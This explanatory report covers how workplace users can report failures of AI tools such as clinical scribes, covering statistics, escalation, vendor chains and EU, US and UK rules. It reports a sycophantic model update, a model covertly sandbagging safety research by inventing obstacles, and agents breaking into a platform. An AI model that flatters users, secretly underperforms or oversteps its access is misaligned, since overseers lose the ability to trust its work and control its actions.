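MedStar Health, based in Maryland, has a similar option in its incident form. Raj Ratwani, the MedStar director quoted earlier, called it "a weak solution" that is "not going to catch a whole lot", because staff may blame something other than the AI. MedStar is keeping the option but also plans to test its AI tools regularly, much as the nonprofit Leapfrog Group tests hospitals' prescribing software.

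A reviewer can sometimes identify AI involvement that a report doesn't flag. Joyce and colleagues recommend that every health system keep a searchable list of its AI tools. If a nurse reports a missing allergy and doesn't mention AI, a reviewer could use the list to check whether the clinic was using an AI scribe. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, similarly recommends that, for every harmful omission, the reporting process establish whether an AI system was active.

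Joyce and colleagues also suggest a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button for outputs that look wrong. A button takes a second to use, but staff use it unevenly. In the interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, one person said, "Some people feel motivated to do that, some don't have time for it." Another said that an agree-or-disagree button is "not monitoring" because it depends on the user clicking. The ward with the most failures could therefore record the fewest clicks if its staff are too busy to use the button.

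Economou runs the Duke program that she and her co-authors describe. They do not say how many reports staff have flagged or how many faults the flags have revealed.

### What a useful report contains

A reviewer can do little with the report "AI scribe made an error". *From model failure to system harm* proposes more fields than most incident forms have, including the setting, the severity, the group of patients affected and whether the problem has happened before. The table applies six of the most important fields to the penicillin case, with invented details.

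| Field | In the penicillin case | Who or what could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | The scribe's name, its version and the clinic's note template | The software |
| Input | The recording, in which the patient mentions a rash and a swollen face | The software, if the clinic keeps recordings |
| Output | A draft note without the allergy | The software |
| User's response | One doctor approved the note, another prescribed flucloxacillin, and the nurse stopped the dose | The nurse and the patient's record |
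| Consequence | No harm, but a severe reaction was possible | The nurse, with a reviewer's opinion |
| Number of uses | 6,000 notes that month | The hospital's usage records |

A count of failure reports means little without the number of times the tool was used, which comes from the tool rather than from the nurse's report. Twelve reports about 600 notes is one for every 50, while 12 about 60,000 notes is one for every 5,000.

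Duke's dashboards show "normalized" counts for each tool and location, which should make it easier to compare a heavily used tool with a rarely used one. Sharing data between hospitals can also help. Joyce and colleagues describe an American College of Radiology registry that automatically collects results from certain AI tools at participating organisations. The combined data can reveal trends sooner than any one organisation's data could.

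### Comparing one tool's reports with the others'

Even if nobody knows how often people use each tool, an analyst can still compare what the reports are about. Drug regulators do this with side effects, because they don't know exactly how many people took each drug. They look for disproportionality, which means that a side effect makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports.

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed a simple version with British data. Suppose a group of hospitals has 1,000 reports about AI tools, 40 of them about one scribe.

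| | Omissions | Other failures | All reports | Share that are omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This scribe | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |
| All other tools | 48 | 912 | 960 | 5% |

The proportional reporting ratio is 0.30 divided by 0.05, or 6. If omissions were as common in the scribe's reports as in reports about other systems, only about two of the 40 would concern them.

Evans and colleagues considered a ratio worth investigating if there were at least three cases, the ratio was at least 2, and chi-squared was at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from those expected if the tool and the type of failure were unrelated. Here it is about 43, and the scribe easily meets all three criteria.

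The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that regulators often use the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the ratio, to allow for small numbers. For 12 omissions in 40 reports, the lower end of a 95 percent interval is about 3.5. If the scribe had only ten reports, three of them about omissions, the ratio would still be 6 but the lower end would be about 2.2. The agency says the choice of threshold affects the results more than the choice of formula. A low threshold produces more alarms than anyone can check, while a high one delays or prevents the discovery of real problems.

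A ratio of 6 does not mean that the scribe leaves things out six times as often as other tools. Omissions may make up a larger share of its reports only because a scribe doesn't sound alarms, so nobody can report it for false alarms. Comparing it with other scribes would be fairer.

The ratio can also hide a problem. Suppose a bad update makes the scribe crash and staff send 200 reports about it. The 12 omissions are now 5 percent of 240 reports, and the ratio falls to 1, although the scribe leaves out as much as before. If every kind of failure doubles, the ratio stays the same. Analysts therefore also need to watch the total number of reports.

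Most signals are not new discoveries. Evans and colleagues tried their method on 15 newly marketed drugs with many reports and found 481 signals. Seventy percent were already known side effects, and another 13 percent probably came from the patients' illnesses. The remaining 17 percent, about 82 signals, needed further investigation. Similarly, an AI tool used in intensive care could attract many reports that mention deaths because its patients are so ill.

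*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that several published drug studies have misused these ratios to claim that a drug caused harm or to calculate how often it did. The review recommends combining the ratio with a careful reading of individual cases. A hospital with 40 reports should probably read them all. The ratio is more useful for a state or national database that receives too many reports to read closely. Regulators tested these methods on drug reports, so anyone who uses them for AI would first need to check that they find faults already known from other evidence.

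### Estimating the failures that nobody reported

A hospital can estimate how many failures it has missed by searching for them in two ways and checking how much the results overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many animals live in an area.

Suppose reviewers compare a month of AI-drafted notes with the recordings and find 50 failures. Staff reported 20 failures that month, ten of which the reviewers also found. Staff therefore reported 20 percent of the failures the reviewers found. If they reported the same share of all failures, their 20 reports imply a total of about 100. The two lists contain 60 different failures, so about 40 are on neither.

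This works only if reviewers and staff find failures independently, but both are likely to find the obvious ones. Suppose the scribe really made 300 mistakes, of which 60 were obvious, such as a garbled drug name, and 240 were subtle. The table shows what each group might find.

| | Really there | Found by reviewers | Reported by staff | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious failures | 60 | 40 | 15 | 10 |
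| Subtle failures | 240 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | 300 | 50 | 20 | 10 |

The totals are the same as before, so the hospital would again estimate 100 failures and a reporting rate of 20 percent. There are actually 300 failures, and staff reported fewer than 7 percent of them. If the hospital separates the two kinds, the formula correctly gives 60 obvious failures, but it can't estimate the subtle ones because none of them is on both lists.

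The estimate can also be too high. If reviewers check mainly daytime notes and most reports come from the night shift, few failures will appear on both lists, even if the two lists together include nearly all of them. The hospital must also be able to match reports with reviewers' findings about the same note, which is difficult if it has removed identifying details from the reports.

Reviewing records takes a lot of work, but it provides a failure rate, which reports alone can't. *From model failure to system harm* describes a review of a language model that advised clinicians at 16 Kenyan primary care clinics. Reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations had reached the final documentation. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no serious adverse events that its researchers judged related to the model, so a harmful recommendation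 does not always lead to harm. If those clinics had also collected failure reports, they could have checked how many of the 115 recommendations had been reported.

### What zero reports can mean

Inspectors searched Veterans Affairs' safety reports for AI and found none, but this may reveal little about safety if most failures go unreported. Suppose each failure has a one in twenty chance of appearing in a report. The chance that a single failure goes unreported is then 0.95, and the chance that ten all go unreported is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. Zero reports would remain plausible with up to about 58 failures, where the chance of seeing none is still just over 5 percent, the conventional cutoff for considering a result too unlikely.

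A reporting rate of one in twenty is realistic for hospitals. *A medically grounded LLM agent–based tool to detect patient safety events* cites research suggesting that more than 95 percent of the safety events documented in medical records are missing from official safety records. That figure is not specific to AI, and staff may report an even smaller share of AI failures because they often don't recognise them.

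If staff report half of all failures, a hospital could plausibly receive no reports after as many as four failures. If they report one in a hundred, it could plausibly receive none after almost 300. So a hospital must estimate its reporting rate before it can treat a lack of reports as reassuring. Even then, the calculation assumes that every failure is equally likely to be reported. If the night shift never files reports, the hospital can't use the lack of reports to judge how the tool performs at night.

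### When the number of reports misleads

A rise in reports can be good news. Suppose an AI scribe makes 400 mistakes in a year and staff report 20 of them, or 5 percent. The supplier then halves the number of mistakes, and the hospital teaches its staff to recognise and report them. The next year, staff report 30 of the 200 mistakes, or 15 percent. A director who sees only that reports have risen by half might conclude that the scribe is getting worse. If she then criticises the staff, they may stop reporting.

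The European Medicines Agency lists other reasons why reports can increase without a new hazard. More people may be using the product, several people may report the same event, or publicity about an unfounded concern may prompt people to report. Regulators call this last effect stimulated reporting, and the agency says lawsuits can also trigger it. Tracking each fault's share of the reports, instead of the total, reduces the effect of general publicity about a product, but it doesn't help if the publicity is about one particular fault.

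People can also have reasons to encourage reports. A department that wanted a different AI scribe might report every slip by the one it got, and a supplier might urge its customers to complain about a rival's product. In a labor dispute, a union might ask call center agents to log every mistake by a chatbot that threatens their jobs. Suppose reports then rise from 15 to 150 in two weeks. The chatbot may be no worse than before, and 150 may be closer to the true number of mistakes than 15 was. A manager could check by reading the company's records of 30 chats that agents complained about. If 27 contain real mistakes, the agents' motive hardly matters. Managers can also distort the numbers, for example when their bonuses depend on a low count of failures.

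A single serious report can matter more than the number of reports. Only two of the 943 device reports that Babic and colleagues examined concerned a platform that lets staff monitor patients' heart rates remotely. In both cases, the platform had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Neither patient suffered severe harm, but another patient might die if the same failure happened again. Ranking devices by number of reports would put this platform near the bottom.

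### Sorting reports, pausing a system and replying

Somebody therefore has to read reports as they arrive. *From model failure to system harm* recommends reviewing serious events immediately and checking the rest for patterns at regular intervals. It advises escalating a single grave event, a recurring one, a failure rate above an agreed limit, or an unresolved safety signal. The hospital would then contain the problem, investigate and correct it, and retest the system. It could also restore an earlier version or withdraw the system. The article sets no numerical limits because they depend on the tool and the setting.

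Hospitals that use AI scribes can't rely on official guidance for those limits. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an October 2026 analysis of guidance on these tools, found that the guidance does not consistently specify which errors in notes, or how large a decline in quality, should trigger escalation. A hospital could review any missing allergy, wrong dose or note about the wrong patient the same day, even if nobody was harmed, and read other reports once a week.

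Managers who handle incident reports also want faster warnings. In *Nurse and Other Healthcare Managers' Experiences and Recommendations for Patient Incident Reporting*, three of six discussion groups wanted an immediate alarm for serious events and near misses. All six groups considered the lack of AI in their reporting software a shortcoming, and participants suggested using it to group similar incidents, which people often classify inconsistently. Grouping them could reveal a pattern sooner, but an AI tool can also overlook things, so investigators should still have access to the reporter's own words.

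Someone who spots a dangerous fault while reading failure reports also needs a way to have the system paused. NASA has no authority to correct hazards, so it can only alert others. Duke's reviewers work directly with the people responsible for each tool, so a fix can follow more quickly, but staff have to trust their own employer with the report. A health system could combine the two, with an outside office to receive sensitive reports and a named person inside who must respond to its alerts.

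Joyce and colleagues also recommend deciding before the launch how staff will work while the tool is paused. If a hospital turns off its scribe, doctors can type their notes again. If it turns off a sepsis alert, nurses may need an older warning score and time to calculate it. Such a plan makes a pause less disruptive, so managers have less reason to delay one. The hospital could let the safety officer on duty stop a tool for up to two days without asking the executive who bought it, and leave longer pauses to a committee.

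The person who reported the failure should then hear what happened. Once NASA has returned the name strip, it can't write to individual pilots about the outcome, so it relies on the newsletter. A hospital that knows who sent a report can reply directly. It might tell the nurse that reviewers compared 200 notes with their recordings, found seven missing allergies and asked the supplier for a fix. If they found no other missing allergies, it should tell her that too, and what they checked. A reply that only defends the system, like the ones Allegheny County's screeners described, may discourage further reports.

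### Has anyone tested such a channel?

No trial or before-and-after study appears to have tested whether a reporting channel for AI failures uncovers more of them or reduces harm. The accounts of the Duke and MedStar channels describe how they work but report no results. *From model failure to system harm* acknowledges that nobody has tested its template in practice, and that there is little evidence that AI governance of any kind reduces harm to patients.

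Aviation has a much longer record of failure reporting, but the evidence that it helps is mostly examples. NASA chose the successful alerts in its briefing, and the person who credited the reports with the sterile cockpit rule was running the program. These examples show that reports can lead to specific repairs, but not how many accidents they have prevented.

A planned trial will at least collect AI failures systematically. *Nurse-Led Large Language Model Chatbot for Predicting and Preventing Complications* (August 2026) is the protocol for a randomised trial with patients recovering from heart bypass surgery. The researchers have defined AI errors in advance to include any case in which the system fails to give a high-risk warning in the 48 hours before a serious complication or an unplanned return to hospital. They will count these missed warnings even if no nurse noticed them at the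 time. Staff will summarise possible errors on standard forms, and an independent board will decide whether they come from the model, the data or the way people used the system. The trial will test the chatbot rather than the reporting process, so it can't show whether the forms and the board make patients safer.

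## Do failures seen at work reach the developers, and what does the law require?

A hospital that finds its AI scribe leaving out allergies can switch it off or change the note template, but only a developer can repair the software. The developer may be the vendor that sold the scribe or the company that made the language model inside it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. No published study appears to have followed failure reports from a workplace to a model company, so nobody knows how many arrive.

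### From the hospital to the vendor

Suppose the safety officer at the invented clinic takes the nurse's report to the vendor. The contract requires a response within four hours if the scribe stops working, but it doesn't cover incorrect notes. The best evidence is the recording of the consultation, but it contains the patient's voice and medical history, so the hospital's privacy staff may take weeks to approve sending it. Without the recording, the vendor has only one sentence about a missing allergy and can't reproduce the fault.

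Public agencies often buy AI under purchasing rules that are decades old. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who worked on technology purchasing or governance in seven American cities. Five of the cities could not build AI systems themselves and bought them through the procedures that also cover pencils and school buses. Under these procedures, the price helps determine how much checking a purchase gets, so staff could acquire a cheap or free AI tool without the usual scrutiny. But a free chatbot can give wrong advice about benefits as easily as an expensive one. It may also come with standard terms that nobody at the city negotiated, and the vendor may have no one assigned to take caseworkers' complaints.

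The cities' procedures left three problems unsolved. Vendors knew far more about their products than the cities did, cities had trouble asking more of vendors, and it was unclear who should look after a system once it was running. The third problem matters most for failure reports, because failures start to appear after the contract begins, when the purchasing department has largely finished its work.

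Johnson and colleagues found the cities through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large ones. They interviewed neither vendors nor the frontline users of the tools, so the study covers the terms on which a city could complain but not what happens when it does.

### From the vendor to the model company

The vendor must first work out what went wrong. The speech recognition may have mistranscribed "penicillin", the template may have had no place for allergies, or the language model may have left out the sentence. The vendor can fix the first two itself, and can sometimes correct the third by changing its instructions to the model. Many reports therefore don't need to go beyond the vendor.

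If the fault lies in the model, the vendor, as one of the model company's many customers, may have only a general support form for reporting it. The vendor may also have promised the hospital not to pass on patient data. The model company commonly promises business customers not to train on their data, and lets some of them arrange for it to keep no record of what they send. These promises protect patients, but they also prevent the company from looking up what its model did.

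Version numbers also may not identify the model behind a failure. The nurse's report might name version 4.2 of the scribe, but the vendor may have switched that version to a different language model in March without changing the number. The model company also uses a different name for its model. Unless the vendor records which model wrote each note, nobody can tell whether two reports concern the same model.

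The most information is lost when many products share a model. Suppose ten vendors use the same model, and each receives three reports of missing allergies in a month. Each vendor might reasonably treat three reports as ordinary errors. The model company could see a pattern in all 30, but only if the vendors passed them on.

### What model companies collect instead

Model companies learn about failures mainly from people who use the companies' own products. They collect ratings, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, read support tickets and analyse usage. In December 2024 Anthropic described Clio, a tool that summarises conversations, strips out private details and groups similar ones, so that staff can see patterns without reading anyone's chats. Early results covered a million conversations from the free and Pro versions of its Claude chatbot, which individuals use, so they would not have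 included a nurse working with another company's AI scribe.

People rate an answer just after reading it, when they can judge whether it is clear and friendly but often not whether it is right. Collecting more ratings won't fix this. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. So a developer that trains its model to earn good ratings can teach it to please users rather than answer correctly.

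Suppose a vendor tests two versions of its AI scribe. The first misses five allergies in every 1,000 notes, and doctors give 80 percent of its notes a thumbs-up. The second writes more smoothly and gets a thumbs-up on 88 percent, but misses ten allergies. The five extra omissions affect only half a percent of the notes, so even if doctors noticed every one and marked those notes down, the worse version would still score much higher. A nurse who finds a missing allergy that evening has no way to rate the note.

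### The flattering update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The model flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and explained the episode in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this signal, along with other changes, had weakened the main one, which had been limiting the flattery. Before the launch, the standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for flattery that could have confirmed their impression, and it launched the update. It later called this the wrong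 decision and said it would let such concerns block future launches even when the measurements looked good.

The testers' warning was vague, but it was the best evidence OpenAI had of a fault that its measurements did not cover. A company that delayed every release because somebody felt uneasy might never release anything, and OpenAI doesn't say how often testers have felt uneasy about models that turned out fine. But it could have run one more test in response to the warning.

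The correction was quick because millions of people could see the flattery and complain about it in public. An AI scribe that omits an allergy from one in every hundred notes does not draw public complaints on that scale.

In November 2026, OpenAI described another case in which people noticed a problem that the company's monitors mostly missed. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* reports that a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. They were using the model for their own work, much as a caseworker would, but because they worked for the company that built it, they could reach someone who could investigate without going through a hospital, a vendor and a support form.

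### A shared system for reporting flaws

Outsiders have a harder time reporting failures. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who find flaws in general-purpose AI often don't know where to report them, and may fear that the company will suspend their account or sue them for testing its product. The paper proposes three changes, largely borrowed from computer security.

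People reporting a flaw would use a standard form to identify the system and its version, describe the flaw and explain how to reproduce it. Developers would run programs to receive reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. A coordinating center would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, because a flaw in one model often exists in others.

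The center would help most with the ten vendors in the example above. The promise of legal safety would help a nurse much less, since she was never testing anything and mostly worries about her employer. She also can't reproduce the fault without the recording. A hospital could file the report for her and add the technical details, but the proposal is mainly for researchers. Somebody would also have to pay for the center and sort the reports it receives.

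### What European law requires of employers

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act concern systems it classifies as "high-risk". These include some systems used in employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, and some that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. A system that scores call center agents' performance would probably qualify, while one that only suggests replies probably would not. Whether a scribe qualifies depends on what its maker says it is for.

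The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them. If deployers have reason to think a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend it and promptly tell the developer or distributor and the authorities. If they identify a serious incident, they must tell the developer first, and immediately. The law thus requires the first step in reporting, telling the developer, which hospitals now do only if their contract calls for it or they feel they should.

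Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before making them "subject to the use" of a high-risk system at work. That wording clearly covers a call-center agent whose calls a system grades, but it fits a nurse less well if the system assesses her patients. The article does not require employers to ask either worker what they have noticed or give them a way to report it. It does require that the people who oversee the system have training, authority and support, and a nurse could cite this if her hospital assigned her that oversight without giving her time for it.

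None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then can stay under the old rules unless their design changes significantly. For systems meant for public authorities, A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives a final deadline of August 2, 2030. A caseworker could therefore use an older risk score for almost four more years before her agency has to monitor it under the Act.

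The same amendments weakened a duty that could have helped users recognise failures. Employers previously had to ensure, as best they could, that staff understood AI well enough. Now they must take measures to "support the development" of that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level.

### Serious incidents, complaints and whistleblowers

*Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. They have 15 days in most cases, 10 if someone has died, and two for the most widespread breaches or disruption. The 15 days can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a hospital that delays telling the developer leaves the developer less time to report. If the AI is a medical device, developers report only breaches of fundamental rights under this article, because device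 law has its own rules for injuries and deaths.

This article has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not start until December 2027. Until then, it is hard to tell which systems a developer would have to report on. The Commission's guidance might have cleared this up, but only the September 2025 draft had been published when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed progress in the summer of 2026.

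Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have separate duties to report incidents. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that these duties covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, but may not cover future ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Regulators are unlikely to learn this way about a missing allergy that a nurse caught in time.

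Individuals can also approach the EU's AI Office, though its three channels are for breaches of the law and not for faults in general:

- Anyone can use the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, but must give their name, and the complaint must concern a system that the AI Office alone supervises. That includes a chatbot whose maker also built the model. It generally excludes a scribe that one company built on another's model.
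- A product vendor can complain about a model company through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). This is the only one of the three that covers the last step of the path. A vendor could use it if the model company withheld information it must provide, but not simply because the model keeps dropping sentences.
- The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to certain developers. The complaints page describes the same tool as open to people connected to deployers too, so a nurse who read both pages couldn't be sure whether she qualified.

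Since August 2, 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* notes that this protection did not automatically apply before then. It covers employees, part-timers and contractors, although some countries may be slow to put it into effect, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The protection helps frontline users, but its scope is narrow for now. A hospital's duty to monitor high-risk systems doesn't begin until 2027 or 2028, so a nurse can hardly report a breach of it before then. Her report might still qualify under the EU whistleblower directive's older provisions on public health or data protection.

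### American and British rules

The White House budget office's memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025, tells federal agencies how to manage "high-impact" AI. It is unusual in mentioning users at all, and its minimum practices include feedback from end users and the public. But each agency decides which of its systems are high-impact, and Veterans Affairs didn't include the chat tools its doctors were using. The memo also doesn't cover county caseworkers or nurses at private hospitals.

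The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, published guidance in September 2025. It recommends voluntary, "blinded" reporting of AI safety events, in which a hospital removes identifying details and shares what happened with an outside body. Other hospitals could then learn of a fault in an AI scribe they also use. The nurse's report still reaches that body only if her hospital picks it up and chooses to send it on.

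California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses catastrophic risks. Developers of the most powerful models must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The public can also report them. These incidents include injuries caused by losing control of a model, but a faulty clinical note or a refused refund is far too minor to qualify. The law's whistleblower provisions protect those developers' employees who work on catastrophic risks. A California nurse is better protected by an older state law that bars hospitals from retaliating against staff who complain about unsafe care.

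Britain has advice on AI in healthcare but no new legal duties. The medicines and devices regulator set up a commission on the subject, which published its final report on September 10, 2026. In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), the interim chief executive of HSSIB, the safety investigations body, welcomed the report and said that patients and staff need "easy routes to raise concerns". The commission can only advise the government, so English nurses still rely on the incident system and the Yellow Card portal.

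| Rule | Position in December 2026 | A new channel for a nurse, agent or caseworker? | A new protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on deployers | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 | No. The employer reports | No |
| EU serious incident rules for high-risk systems | Apply on paper since August 2026 | No. The developer reports | No |
| EU complaint and whistleblower rules | Apply | Yes, for suspected breaches by certain systems' makers or users | Yes, for reporting breaches |
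| M-25-21 | Applies to federal agencies | Feedback only, on high-impact systems | No |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Voluntary | Only if the hospital sets one up | No legal protection |
| British commission | Advisory | No | No |
| SB 53 | Applies | Yes, for critical safety incidents | No |

### The case against heavier duties

The EU delayed its rules because the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late and several countries had not appointed enforcement authorities. The European Parliament and Council concluded that starting on time would have raised costs without justification. A small vendor might have paid lawyers to guess what the law required and then paid again when the standards arrived, using money from the same budget as fixing the scribe.

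A duty to report everything would also overwhelm the people who read the reports. If 1,000 hospitals each had to report the 360 omissions a year that the 30 nurses in the earlier example caught, the authorities would receive 360,000 reports, most describing the same few faults. At ten minutes each, staff would spend 60,000 hours writing them. Penalties can make matters worse if they lead a hospital's lawyers to discourage staff from writing anything down. American aviation encourages pilots to report voluntarily by offering them protection.

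Leaving disclosure to companies has a poor record, at least in public. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) took 307 incidents involving US-listed companies from a public database of AI incidents and searched the companies' filings to the securities regulator over the following year. Only four incidents appeared specifically, and another three appeared through a legal consequence such as a lawsuit or penalty. Filings in 278 cases discussed similar AI risks in general terms. The incidents that appeared tended to have cost a lot of money or led to formal proceedings. The property firm Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million.

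These filings are meant to inform investors, so a company need not mention an incident that wouldn't matter to them. The study doesn't suggest that anyone broke the law. The database also draws on news coverage, and Alphabet and Meta account for more than half of its incidents. But if companies seldom disclose failures in these filings that were already in the news, they are very unlikely to disclose ones that only a nurse saw.

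Some useful duties would cost little and need no technical standard. A law or contract could require the vendor to name a person who receives failure reports, tell customers when it changes the underlying model, and say within a month what it did about each serious report. A large hospital group could ask for these terms the next time it buys an AI scribe. A small city has less bargaining power, but it could copy the clauses or buy jointly with its neighbors.
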